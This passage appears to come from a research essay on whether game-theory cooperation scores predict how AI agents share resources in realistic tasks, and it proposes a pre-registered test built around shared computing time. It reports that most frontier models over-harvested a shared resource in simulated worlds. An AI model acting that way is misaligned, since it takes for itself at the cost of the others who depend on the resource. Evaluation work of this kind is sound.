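*OpenSocialJax* (2026) provides roughly the second half of such a comparison by placing self-interested agents in two open-ended simulated worlds. In one, cleaning reduces an agent's own reward but lets apples grow for everyone. In the other, agents harvest apples that grow back more slowly if they take too many. Every frontier model except Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well in the harvest world as a program that takes all it can. An earlier Claude Opus model had the highest cooperation rate in Affonso's games, but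 one match between different versions isn't enough to test whether game scores predict cooperation in richer settings.

In these worlds too, differences in skill can look like differences in cooperation. Contributions to the public good increased, but the researchers attribute this to agents learning late how to make the necessary tools, not to growing cooperation. Testing a matrix-game forecast in these worlds would require separating skill from cooperation, as Yadav and colleagues did in a task where agents lost nothing by helping.

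### A stronger test

A stronger test needs a task in which cooperating lowers a team's own grade. Suppose four teams share a supply of computing time small enough to run out, and the prompt tells each team to maximize the grade for its own part of the report. Using another hour improves that part but leaves less time for the other teams. Researchers could first run the task with fixed allocations to measure both effects. They could then adjust the grading until an extra hour raises a team's grade by 0.7 points and lowers the others' grades by 2.7 in total, the same trade-off as taking one token from Kumar and colleagues' shared pool. The test would be whether game scores predict how many hours a team gives up, with the quality of its work recorded separately.

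The game should resemble the task because general measures tend to predict specific behavior poorly. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports that broad personality questionnaires were poor predictors of what models did in particular tasks, and that questions about the specific behavior were substantially better under the right conditions. One of those conditions was that the questions and the task shared a session, so a test meant to predict behavior in deployment should run the game and the task in separate sessions.

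Next, the researchers would change the same incentive in both settings. A charge of 0.3 points for each token or hour taken leaves the temptation in place, because taking one still gains 0.4, but a charge of 1 point removes it. If a model takes less from the pool only when the charge reaches 1, it should do the same with computing time. The researchers would keep the model version, reasoning settings and stated goal identical in the game and the task. They would also test several wordings of each to see how much the results depend on the prompt.

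Partners should change between the two settings. Each model would play the game with one common set of partners, then work with models from other developers and with scripted agents that either overuse the computing time or save it.

To rule out ability as the explanation, the researchers would compare a forecast based only on how well each model does the work alone with one that also uses its game scores. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses this approach for other tendencies, such as answering questions that the available information can't settle. The game scores are useful only if they improve forecasts for models, and preferably whole model families, that the researchers left out when fitting the formula.

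They should also publish the forecasts before running the work task, along with the results that would count as failure. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) similarly propose judging agent benchmarks by how well rankings on a test match rankings outside it. They cite a contest in which the ranking of teams on public planning tasks correlated at 0.69 with the ranking on hidden ones. For tasks that involved carrying out plans, the correlation was −0.13, although with only 13 teams the true correlation could easily be moderately positive. If rankings can change that much within one contest, a forecast about office work based on a payoff table should be tested before anyone relies on it.

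The number of available models limits what such a test can show about rankings. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 between game scores and behavior at work, researchers would need about 29 unrelated models. They would need about 85 to detect a correlation of 0.3, and nearly 400 to detect one as weak as the human average of 0.14, far more than the number of developers that train their own frontier models. Testing how models respond to incentives is more practical because it requires only a handful of models.
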